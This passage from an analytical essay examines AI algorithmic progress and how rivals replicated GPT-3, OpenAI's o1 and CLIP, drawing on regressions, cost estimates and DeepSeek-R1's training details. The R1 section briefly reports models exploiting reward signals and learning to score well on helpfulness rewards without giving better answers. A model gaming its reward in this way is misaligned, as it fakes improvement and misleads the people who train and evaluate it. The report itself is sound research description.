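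The benefit is modest at the smallest scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of better hardware. This scale is an extreme case, since a chip of the kind DeepSeek used performs 10¹⁶ operations in about half a minute. Companies that seriously try to match a frontier model differ in compute by factors of perhaps ten or a hundred, so those with more compute do benefit more, but by much less than the gap between 20 and 3,360 suggests.

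Publication may nevertheless be especially valuable to followers who cannot afford large experiments. An invention that helps only at scale shows little benefit in a small run, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some could even reduce performance there. Moonshot's cheap tests of expert ratios and attention heads worked because the effects of those settings were predictable. A small team that compared the LSTM and the transformer in 2017 using only its own runs would have underestimated the difference. A leader that publishes results from larger runs shows such teams which design is worth the money.

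The measured gain from an architecture also depends on what it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on increasingly large budgets. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. For a follower today, the realistic alternative to a leader's architecture is another recent published design, and the swaps among linear and Mamba-type layers suggest that the difference would be small. The 352-fold figure describes the loss to a follower who had no transformer of any kind, and hardly anyone is in that position.

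### From 29 million weights to a frontier model

These figures rest on a very long extrapolation. The fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the breakdown applies to a run about a million times larger. DeepSeek-V3 uses more than a thousand times as many weights for each token as the largest transformer in the experiments. A slight error in either exponent would lead to a considerably larger error in the estimates at that scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, though the size of the total is less certain than the shares.

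The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each family and used a single LSTM layer because it did better than two, but a more thorough search might have found settings that narrowed the gap. They also left out later versions such as xLSTM. Researchers disagree about whether architecture can change the exponent at all. Several studies found little change, but Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved more steeply than LSTMs on speech, as Gundlach and colleagues found for text.

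The 22,000 estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is 6.5 times the reconstructed total. Better data and tokenizers, which the reconstruction leaves out, could explain some of the gap. The 22,000 could also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that better methods tended to appear in larger models, which makes the effects of method and size hard to separate in historical data. According to that argument, a correction might lower the estimate about tenfold, to around 2,200, somewhat below the reconstruction. The experimental and historical estimates therefore agree to within about a factor of ten, which is decent for this field but far too imprecise to tell how long a particular follower would need.

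Measuring progress in compute also misses a good deal. FlashAttention makes training faster without changing the number of operations, and some kinds of normalization are useful mainly because they prevent training runs from failing. The experiments only cover inventions up to 2023, before reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost considerably more to run.

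### Compute and "secret sauce" in released models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached the problem from the other end. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted for lucky guesses. They calculated each model's compute with the 6ND rule and then fitted this equation:

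$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the score y of model i in log-odds, a scale on which moving from 50% to 69% is an increase of about 0.8. On the right, c is training compute, δ is a bonus for the period in which the model came out, ν is a bonus for the company that made it, and ε is whatever remains. Mertens and colleagues interpret δ as progress that all developers share and ν as the company's "secret sauce", which might be better data, fine-tuning, engineering or the use of a stronger model as a teacher.

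A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. Dividing any of the other terms by that number converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. Models from the last period had a bonus of 0.692 over those from the first, so shared progress was worth

$$10^{\,0.692/0.789}\approx 7.5$$

times the compute. The same calculation shows that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than the group of small developers used as a baseline. Microsoft and Nvidia were at the top, and DeepSeek's factor was only 2.3. Even after these adjustments, models from the same company differed a great deal. Those at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

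At the frontier, compute mattered most. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. Between the two models, compute grew about 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to chips.

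Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Over the period, the compute needed for an adjusted score of about 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Some of that drop may come from distillation, because the 6ND rule counts only the compute used in a model's own training. When a company distils a large model into a small one, the rule leaves out the large model's compute.

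The results also call for caution because the sample's 770 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard are built on only 211 base models, so many are fine-tuned versions of the same model rather than separate attempts to train one from scratch. The bonuses for OpenAI and Anthropic are very uncertain. The estimate for OpenAI is 0.805, which corresponds to a tenfold advantage, but its standard error is 0.692, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The regression can therefore show that some companies have a secret sauce, but not how much the leading closed developers have.

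The regression also doesn't measure the value of the transformer, because nearly all the models in the sample use one. The estimated return to compute may include some of the transformer's benefit, since an LSTM gained less from each additional operation in the small experiments. Compute can therefore explain most of the differences among models that share an architecture, even if that architecture was the largest single advance of the decade.

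The regression gives some support to the idea that large developers gain more from better methods. Mertens and colleagues also fitted it separately to the major developers' 61 larger and 61 smaller models. The coefficients for the larger models imply shared progress of about 51-fold, while those for the smaller models imply only 1.7-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. But errors in the compute figures would produce a similar pattern, because they weaken the apparent effect of compute and so inflate every estimate expressed in units of compute. The larger models include the closed ones, whose compute outsiders mostly have to guess.

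### What Anthropic's figures imply for the regression

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had helped write the 2020 scaling laws, gave a very different account in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Some laws use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for regulation, which is only about 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

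Mertens and colleagues had to rely on compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 closed models, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. If every estimate for a company is ten times too high, its models seem to have needed ten times more compute than they did, and its secret sauce looks ten times weaker than it is. Overestimates for frontier models in general would make compute look more important to progress, and methods less important, than they were.

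The comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 depends heavily on one such estimate, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the company, which leaves −1.3 for the model itself (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). GPT-4.5 therefore did much worse than the regression predicts for its estimated training compute. OpenAI may have trained it inefficiently, or the estimate may be too high. If the true figure were 45 times lower, at about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the unexplained shortfall would disappear. Compute would then account for 1.6 of the 2.5, or roughly two thirds, and better methods for most of the rest.

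This rough calculation holds the other coefficients fixed, and Kaplan's remark was about Claude models, so it doesn't establish the true compute of GPT-4.5. But it shows how much of the headline result depends on a number that no outsider knows. When Mertens and colleagues reran their analysis without the 16 models, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. That is reassuring about the models with public compute figures, but the rerun excludes many of the models whose secret methods are in question.

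The two accounts also cover different periods and kinds of model. The regression ends in March 2025 and excludes ten reasoning models because the data do not include the compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues included them, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become the leading models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that they brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times faster than other models. Kaplan's statement about recent years may therefore be right even if compute mattered most until early 2025.

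Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and if the benefits of some algorithms appear only at scale, some of those experiments must be large. A company with more chips can therefore use some of them to find better methods. Someone analyzing only the final training runs would credit the resulting gains entirely to the methods, even though the extra compute helped produce them.

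### When the gains come from unpublished methods

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that does not depend on outside estimates of compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models before post-training) on a held-out sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is the average loss in predicting the next token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

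*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automating the research, but does not say how much research and compute each contributed.

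*gw's Shortform* (2026), written by an anonymous forum user, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of research and a delayed increase in compute took effect within a few months. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the steep part of the curve need not continue. It would also mean that a leader can accumulate unpublished improvements for a long time and use them all at once, which would give little warning to a follower who has watched only its released models.

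Some of the acceleration could come from the measurement. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and says the held-out sample is small. Two broader indexes of capability show no break in trend. In December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

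Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses against a version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家 gives these values:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. Since models with equally good bases can score so differently, the base model's architecture does not determine capability on its own. Most of the improvement must have come after pretraining, chiefly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning,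 so a developer trying to replicate these models could not have achieved it from a full description of the network alone.

The disadvantage of not knowing a leader's methods can be measured in compute. Suppose a leader trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its unpublished methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 5. A follower with the same architecture and only public methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 75 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, to reach the same performance. If the gain grows with scale, the follower will need a larger multiple of the leader's compute to match the next generation of models. A follower that finds equally good methods, even different ones, needs no extra compute.

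Leading developers behave as if their methods are worth protecting. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence its reviewers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity, and companies keep many secrets that would be of little use to a rival, so the redactions are weak evidence of how much these methods are worth.

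The one direct comparison of two companies' base models comes from Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's held-out code, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Microsoft described this as close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest closed models in July 2026. Unpublished methods evidently did not keep Microsoft from reaching that level. But Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI with enormous computing resources, and it called its access to the test data a special case. A company without those advantages could have taken much longer. The figure also does not measure the effects of post-training.

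## How long did it take others to match GPT-3 and o1?

OpenAI described the design of GPT-3 in May 2020, and another company took 23 months to release a model meant to replicate it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, but kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek released a close match four months later. If other companies had mainly needed a published design, they should have matched GPT-3 faster than o1.

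### GPT-3 and its followers

GPT-3 was much like GPT-2 but far larger, with 175 billion weights. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train it, roughly a tenth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. The fullest account of how others caught up is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, in which Ben Cottier studied nine models. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. Gopher had 280 billion weights and took nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could get access.

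These intervals depend heavily on where the clock starts and stops. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper. DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, and Meta took four months to publish OPT-175B. His dates give quite different lags:

| Interval measured | To Gopher | To OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's publication to the end of the follower's training | 7 months | about 19–20 months |
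| Publication to publication | about 19 months | 23 months |
| End of training to end of training | about 14 months | about 27 months |

The seven-month figure understates DeepMind's lag because it leaves out the time when only OpenAI knew about GPT-3. An outsider who relied on published papers would have overestimated the lag at 19 months.

Few organizations could build a model like GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known model like it came from a machine learning company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included one. Universities, volunteer groups and very small companies could read the same description of the architecture, but none had trained an equivalent alone.

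### What it cost to copy GPT-3

Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. His estimate for Meta's OPT-175B was $1.7 million. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, he put the totals at about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. OpenAI's core team had 25 people, and Meta's had 11.

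Better chips account for most of the fall in cost. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and Meta used the A100, with a peak of 312 trillion. Meta also reported running its chips at 47% of their peak, against 21% for OpenAI. The ratio of useful work per chip was therefore

$$\frac{312\times 0.47}{125\times 0.21}\approx 5.6$$

Both chips cost about the same to rent by 2022, so this alone would make the run more than five times cheaper. The exact ratio is uncertain because developers may measure utilization differently. Free software also helped. OpenAI had not released its tools for training across many chips, but Nvidia's Megatron filled much of that gap, and Meta used it for OPT-175B.

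Compute was still the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that the average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3's dataset would have cost only about $660,000. But hiring was harder than the salaries suggest, because few engineers had trained models of this size. Money could partly make up for inexperience. With a computing budget of $2 million, a developer would have needed staff and hardware like those of the top three to seven AI companies. With $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

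EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 without that kind of money. Its founders hoped to release the code and weights of a similar model as soon as August 2021, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*. The group instead stopped at 20 billion weights. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as the largest dense language model with public weights at the time. The model took about a sixth of GPT-3's compute to train and performed significantly worse than GPT-3.

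EleutherAI had trained it on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave lent for free. Sid Black, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips, though he put the chance that it had the necessary skills at only 40% to 50%. Members have also said they stopped at 20 billion weights partly by choice. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the limits of volunteer groups than it first appears.

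### What the 23 months measure

Meta spent only a small part of the 23 months copying GPT-3. Cottier estimates that it took 78 days from the start of the project to the trained model, including 33 days of training. Publication came four months later, so the project had not begun for about 16 of the 23 months. Meta may have needed some of that time to buy chips and gain experience with smaller models. But much of the delay came from waiting for a company that could afford a copy to decide to make one and share it.

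Most developers who could have copied GPT-3 exactly had little reason to, because a new result brings more attention than a replica and often a more useful product. Cottier found nine other GPT-3-like models that came before OPT-175B, and the developers of each had changed something, such as the size, the language or the way they divided compute between weights and data. None of these developers made their models' weights widely available.

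OPT-175B may not have been a successful replication. Cottier required a replication to have the same architecture as GPT-3 and score within 2% of it on shared benchmarks. OPT-175B only just qualified, with accuracy about 2% lower on average across 14 tests. People who used both models generally found OPT-175B much worse. Cottier later agreed that it was very likely significantly less capable, and wrote that he would probably not count it as a success if he were redoing the study.

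If OPT-175B is not counted, it took more than 23 months for an openly available model to match GPT-3. One candidate is GLM-130B, which Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu publicized it in August 2022, 27 months after the GPT-3 paper. In the broader sense of replication, which requires neither the same architecture nor public weights, DeepMind had already succeeded with Gopher after seven months.

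These intervals mostly reflect money, engineering and motivation. GPT-3's architecture was public throughout, so none of them measures how long it takes to work out a secret architecture.

### Publicity and delay

Motivation seems to have mattered most for the richest followers. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but in Cottier's view they didn't understand how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably larger models improve. He ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that sped up followers most, ahead of donated computing and free training software.

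The GPT-3 paper drew little public attention at first. OpenAI wrote it in a deliberately dull style and skipped its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak for about six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users posted examples of the model writing software.

Cottier guessed that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. The range is wide because he based the guess on a few interviews and a trend in training compute. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", although DeepMind had already begun to scale up its language models. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise.

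Cottier estimates that OpenAI and DeepMind also held back their papers for about four and nine months, respectively, beyond the time they needed to write them. Both apparently did so partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought the delays probably slowed others significantly but did not estimate by how much. If he is right about publicity, a delay works largely by keeping rivals from learning that the approach pays off, since the GPT-3 paper contained few architectural secrets.

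### The race after o1

A reasoning model such as o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. When OpenAI announced o1, it said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time per answer. It did not publish the algorithm, the training questions or the design of the network.

Mint reports that DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. Alibaba released one named QwQ a week later, less than three months after o1, and Google followed in December. Not all of these early models matched OpenAI's. QwQ solved 50.0% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students, while the December version of o1 solved 79.2%.

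DeepSeek then released the finished R1 in January 2025, with open weights. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the training in detail. The starting point was V3's base model, V3-Base. DeepSeek first trained it into an experimental model, R1-Zero, entirely by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model generated 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct, by comparing it with a known solution or running the code it contained. There was also a reward for using the required format. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then scored each answer against the others:

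$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages that answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring format), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, and it limits the size of each update.

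Unlike PPO, an older algorithm, GRPO doesn't need a second network of about the same size to predict the rewards. But if all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model must therefore already solve some problems, even if only by luck. V3-Base started at 15.6% on the AIME. After 10,400 training steps, without any worked examples of reasoning, R1-Zero reached 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and more of them included checks and fresh attempts.

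R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages. The table shows the scores after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses another model to judge answers to general questions.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning directly on V3-Base | 77.9% | 24.7% |
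| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand solutions from R1-Zero, rewritten to be readable | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | More reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and 200,000 others | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning, with added rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 87.6% |

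R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability in mathematics. The later training stages mainly turned the model into a usable product. In the last stage, DeepSeek used the rewards for general helpfulness in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them taught the model to score well without giving better answers.

All this took 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 5.5% of the chip-hours DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Training R1-Zero took around eight days on 512 chips. These figures cover the successful runs and exclude the experiments that came before them.

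### How close R1 came to o1

R1 matched o1 most closely in mathematics and competitive programming. *DeepSeek-R1* compares it with the December version of o1, using OpenAI's official scores:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
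| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, and o1 solved 80%. Those problems appeared after DeepSeek had trained R1, so memorization alone does not explain the close result in mathematics. But the gap on factual questions was large, so DeepSeek had replicated o1's most striking new ability, not everything it could do.

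Outside estimates suggest that DeepSeek also matched o1 with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, and calls the o1 figure speculative. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training used relatively little compute. Most of the apparent tenfold advantage therefore comes from the base models, V3 and GPT-4o, and is weak evidence about which company needed less compute to learn how to train a model to reason.

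Answers written by OpenAI's models may have made V3-Base a better starting point for R1, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train it contained many of them. But that data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. DeepSeek also applied R1's training method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, and the result scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. Copying o1's outputs can't explain that improvement, because Qwen2-Math-7B also predates o1.

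### The value of knowing that it can be done

Shortly after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", according to Mint. Altman had an interest in presenting rivals as imitators, but there is a good reason to expect that knowing something works makes others more likely to replicate it. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it succeeded. A company that sees a 10% chance of success should not start. If a competitor's product raises that estimate to 60%, the project becomes an excellent bet, even if the company learns nothing about the method.

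Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Academics who knew only the broad outline of its architecture built RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half as much compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. That seems possible for a company with its own strong base model, but there is no public evidence.

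DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest how knowing that a goal is reachable could help. Its researchers tried rewarding each intermediate step of an answer, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model could exploit the reward. They tried tree search similar to that in DeepMind's Go programs, but the number of possible texts was too large. Reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights repeatedly failed to improve AIME results meaningfully. A team with no proof that the goal was reachable might well have given up. DeepSeek moved to larger models, and the method worked. However, DeepSeek does not say how much o1 influenced that decision, and its researchers had published GRPO months before OpenAI announced o1.

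Like o1, GPT-3 showed what was possible, and its architecture was published. Others still took longer to match it than to match o1, so knowing that something works speeds up copying only for those who can afford to act on it.

### Why followers matched o1 sooner

The additional step needed to match o1 was much cheaper than the one needed to match GPT-3. A company trying to match GPT-3 had to train a new model from scratch, at a time when few had ever trained one nearly that large. DeepSeek could match o1 by starting from V3-Base and adding about $300,000 worth of computing. If DeepSeek had begun V3's two-month pretraining run only after o1 appeared, R1 would have come later, probably by more than two months, because such a run also requires preparation.

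More companies were also ready to respond to o1. By 2024 several had strong language models, experienced staff and large numbers of chips, and o1's test scores immediately made the value of the new method obvious. DeepSeek and Alibaba wanted to release open weights, whereas most of the companies that could match GPT-3 in 2021 kept their models private. This affects the comparison because the 23 months for GPT-3 ended with a release of weights, though a restricted one. The four months for o1 may also understate the technical gap, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

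A shared architecture contributed to this readiness. V3 was a transformer that drew on years of published work, and DeepSeek generated the answers for reinforcement learning with the free software vLLM. But DeepSeek did not need to know how o1's network was built, because GRPO requires only a model that generates text and assigns probabilities to it. DeepSeek got substantial gains on both a dense model and mixture-of-experts models.

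The quality of the base model mattered much more. After similar reinforcement learning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Training data mattered as well as size, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model trained on suitable data, improved where other small models did not. All of these models are transformers, so their shared architecture cannot explain why some gained so much more than others.

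## How were contrastive and diffusion models copied?

The followers of GPT-3 and o1 lacked several things, so we can't tell from their delays how much each one mattered. The case of CLIP, OpenAI's model for relating images to text, is clearer. In early 2021 OpenAI published the method and released trained weights, but not the 400 million image-text pairs it had used for training, so a follower with enough chips lacked little besides the data.

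### What OpenAI kept back

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that each turn their input into a vector. OpenAI trained the two together with a contrastive loss on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The core of the method is so short that Radford and colleagues printed it as pseudocode in their paper.

Developers usually test a contrastive model by its "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning its accuracy without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures. They write a caption for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and count how often the caption the model places closest to an image is the right one. The best version of CLIP scored 76.2%, up from 11.5% for an earlier model that learned from web text.

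The same method achieved much less with the public data of the time. Radford and colleagues cut YFCC100M from 100 million photos to 15 million by keeping only those with a natural title or description in English. A CLIP model trained on a subset of YFCC100M scored 31.3%, according to *OpenCLIP*, Hugging Face's documentation of an open-source reimplementation. Part of that shortfall comes from the model's smaller network.

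Large companies could use their own data instead. In February 2021, the same month as the CLIP paper, Google described ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP trained on 1.8 billion private image-text pairs. Google can hardly have copied CLIP that quickly, so the two companies probably reached the idea separately from the same published work. ALIGN's image network was convolutional, whereas OpenAI's best was a transformer. Google released neither its data nor its model, so ALIGN did not help academics and volunteers.

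### Filtering the web with CLIP

The missing data came from LAION, a non-profit group that began as a volunteer effort. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, took image links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with each image's alt-text, the description a page provides in case the image can't be displayed. A lot of alt-text is useless for training because it consists of file names or search keywords. LAION therefore used OpenAI's own CLIP to decide which pairs to keep. It computed a vector u for the image and a vector v for the text, and then their cosine similarity:

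$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION discarded every pair with a similarity below 0.3, a threshold its members chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained, roughly as many as OpenAI had used.

A year later, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 50 billion images. The filter removed about 90% of them and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. Collecting the images didn't require a rich company. LAION rented about 300 small cloud machines, each able to process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take roughly four to six months.

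Training on the data was more demanding. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used up to 1,520 A100 chips, partly on a German public supercomputer and partly on machines belonging to the start-up Stability AI. They trained with OpenCLIP, the open-source reimplementation, with the same image networks as OpenAI and nearly the same training settings. L/14 and H/14 below are a large and a huge vision transformer that cut images into patches 14 pixels wide. LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B.

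| Test | OpenAI CLIP, L/14 | OpenCLIP on LAION-2B, L/14 | OpenCLIP on LAION-2B, H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 75.5% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| VTAB+, average accuracy on 35 datasets | 55.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| MS-COCO, finding the right image for a caption | 61.1% | 71.1% | 73.4% |

LAION announced these models in September 2022 (Beaumont 2022, *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*), about 19 months after the CLIP paper. The L/14 model counts as a replication by most standards, although it needed nearly six times as many different image-text pairs to score just below OpenAI's model on ImageNet. *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* (Wortsman 2023) reports that a still larger OpenCLIP model had reached 80.1% on ImageNet by January 2023.

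The large difference on MS-COCO is harder to explain, since the L/14 networks are the same. Cherti and colleagues fitted a power law relating error to compute for each family of models. On ImageNet, the exponent was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for OpenCLIP's, so ten times the compute cut OpenAI's error by 31% and OpenCLIP's by 22%. On MS-COCO, OpenCLIP improved faster, with an exponent of −0.08 against OpenAI's −0.05, so the same increase in compute cut its error by 17% and OpenAI's by 11%. A change of architecture altered the exponent in the comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the older recurrent networks, but here the exponent differed between models with the same architecture.

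Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference. OpenAI's selection may have favoured the kinds of object in ImageNet, while a filter that keeps only closely matched images and text would help a model on tests of matching images to text. They had used larger batches than OpenAI, but in control experiments batch size changed the results by only 0.2% to 0.5%. Their explanation is plausible, although OpenAI's curve is based on only three models and they could not retrain a model on OpenAI's data.

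### What the filter passed on

LAION's copy depended on OpenAI's released CLIP weights as well as the published design. The weights contained some of what CLIP had learned from its private dataset, and LAION used them to select similar material from the web. *DEMYSTIFYING CLIP DATA*, a 2023 study from Meta, describes this as a form of distillation. It is a weak form, because the new model learns from real captions rather than CLIP's outputs, but those captions are selected using CLIP.

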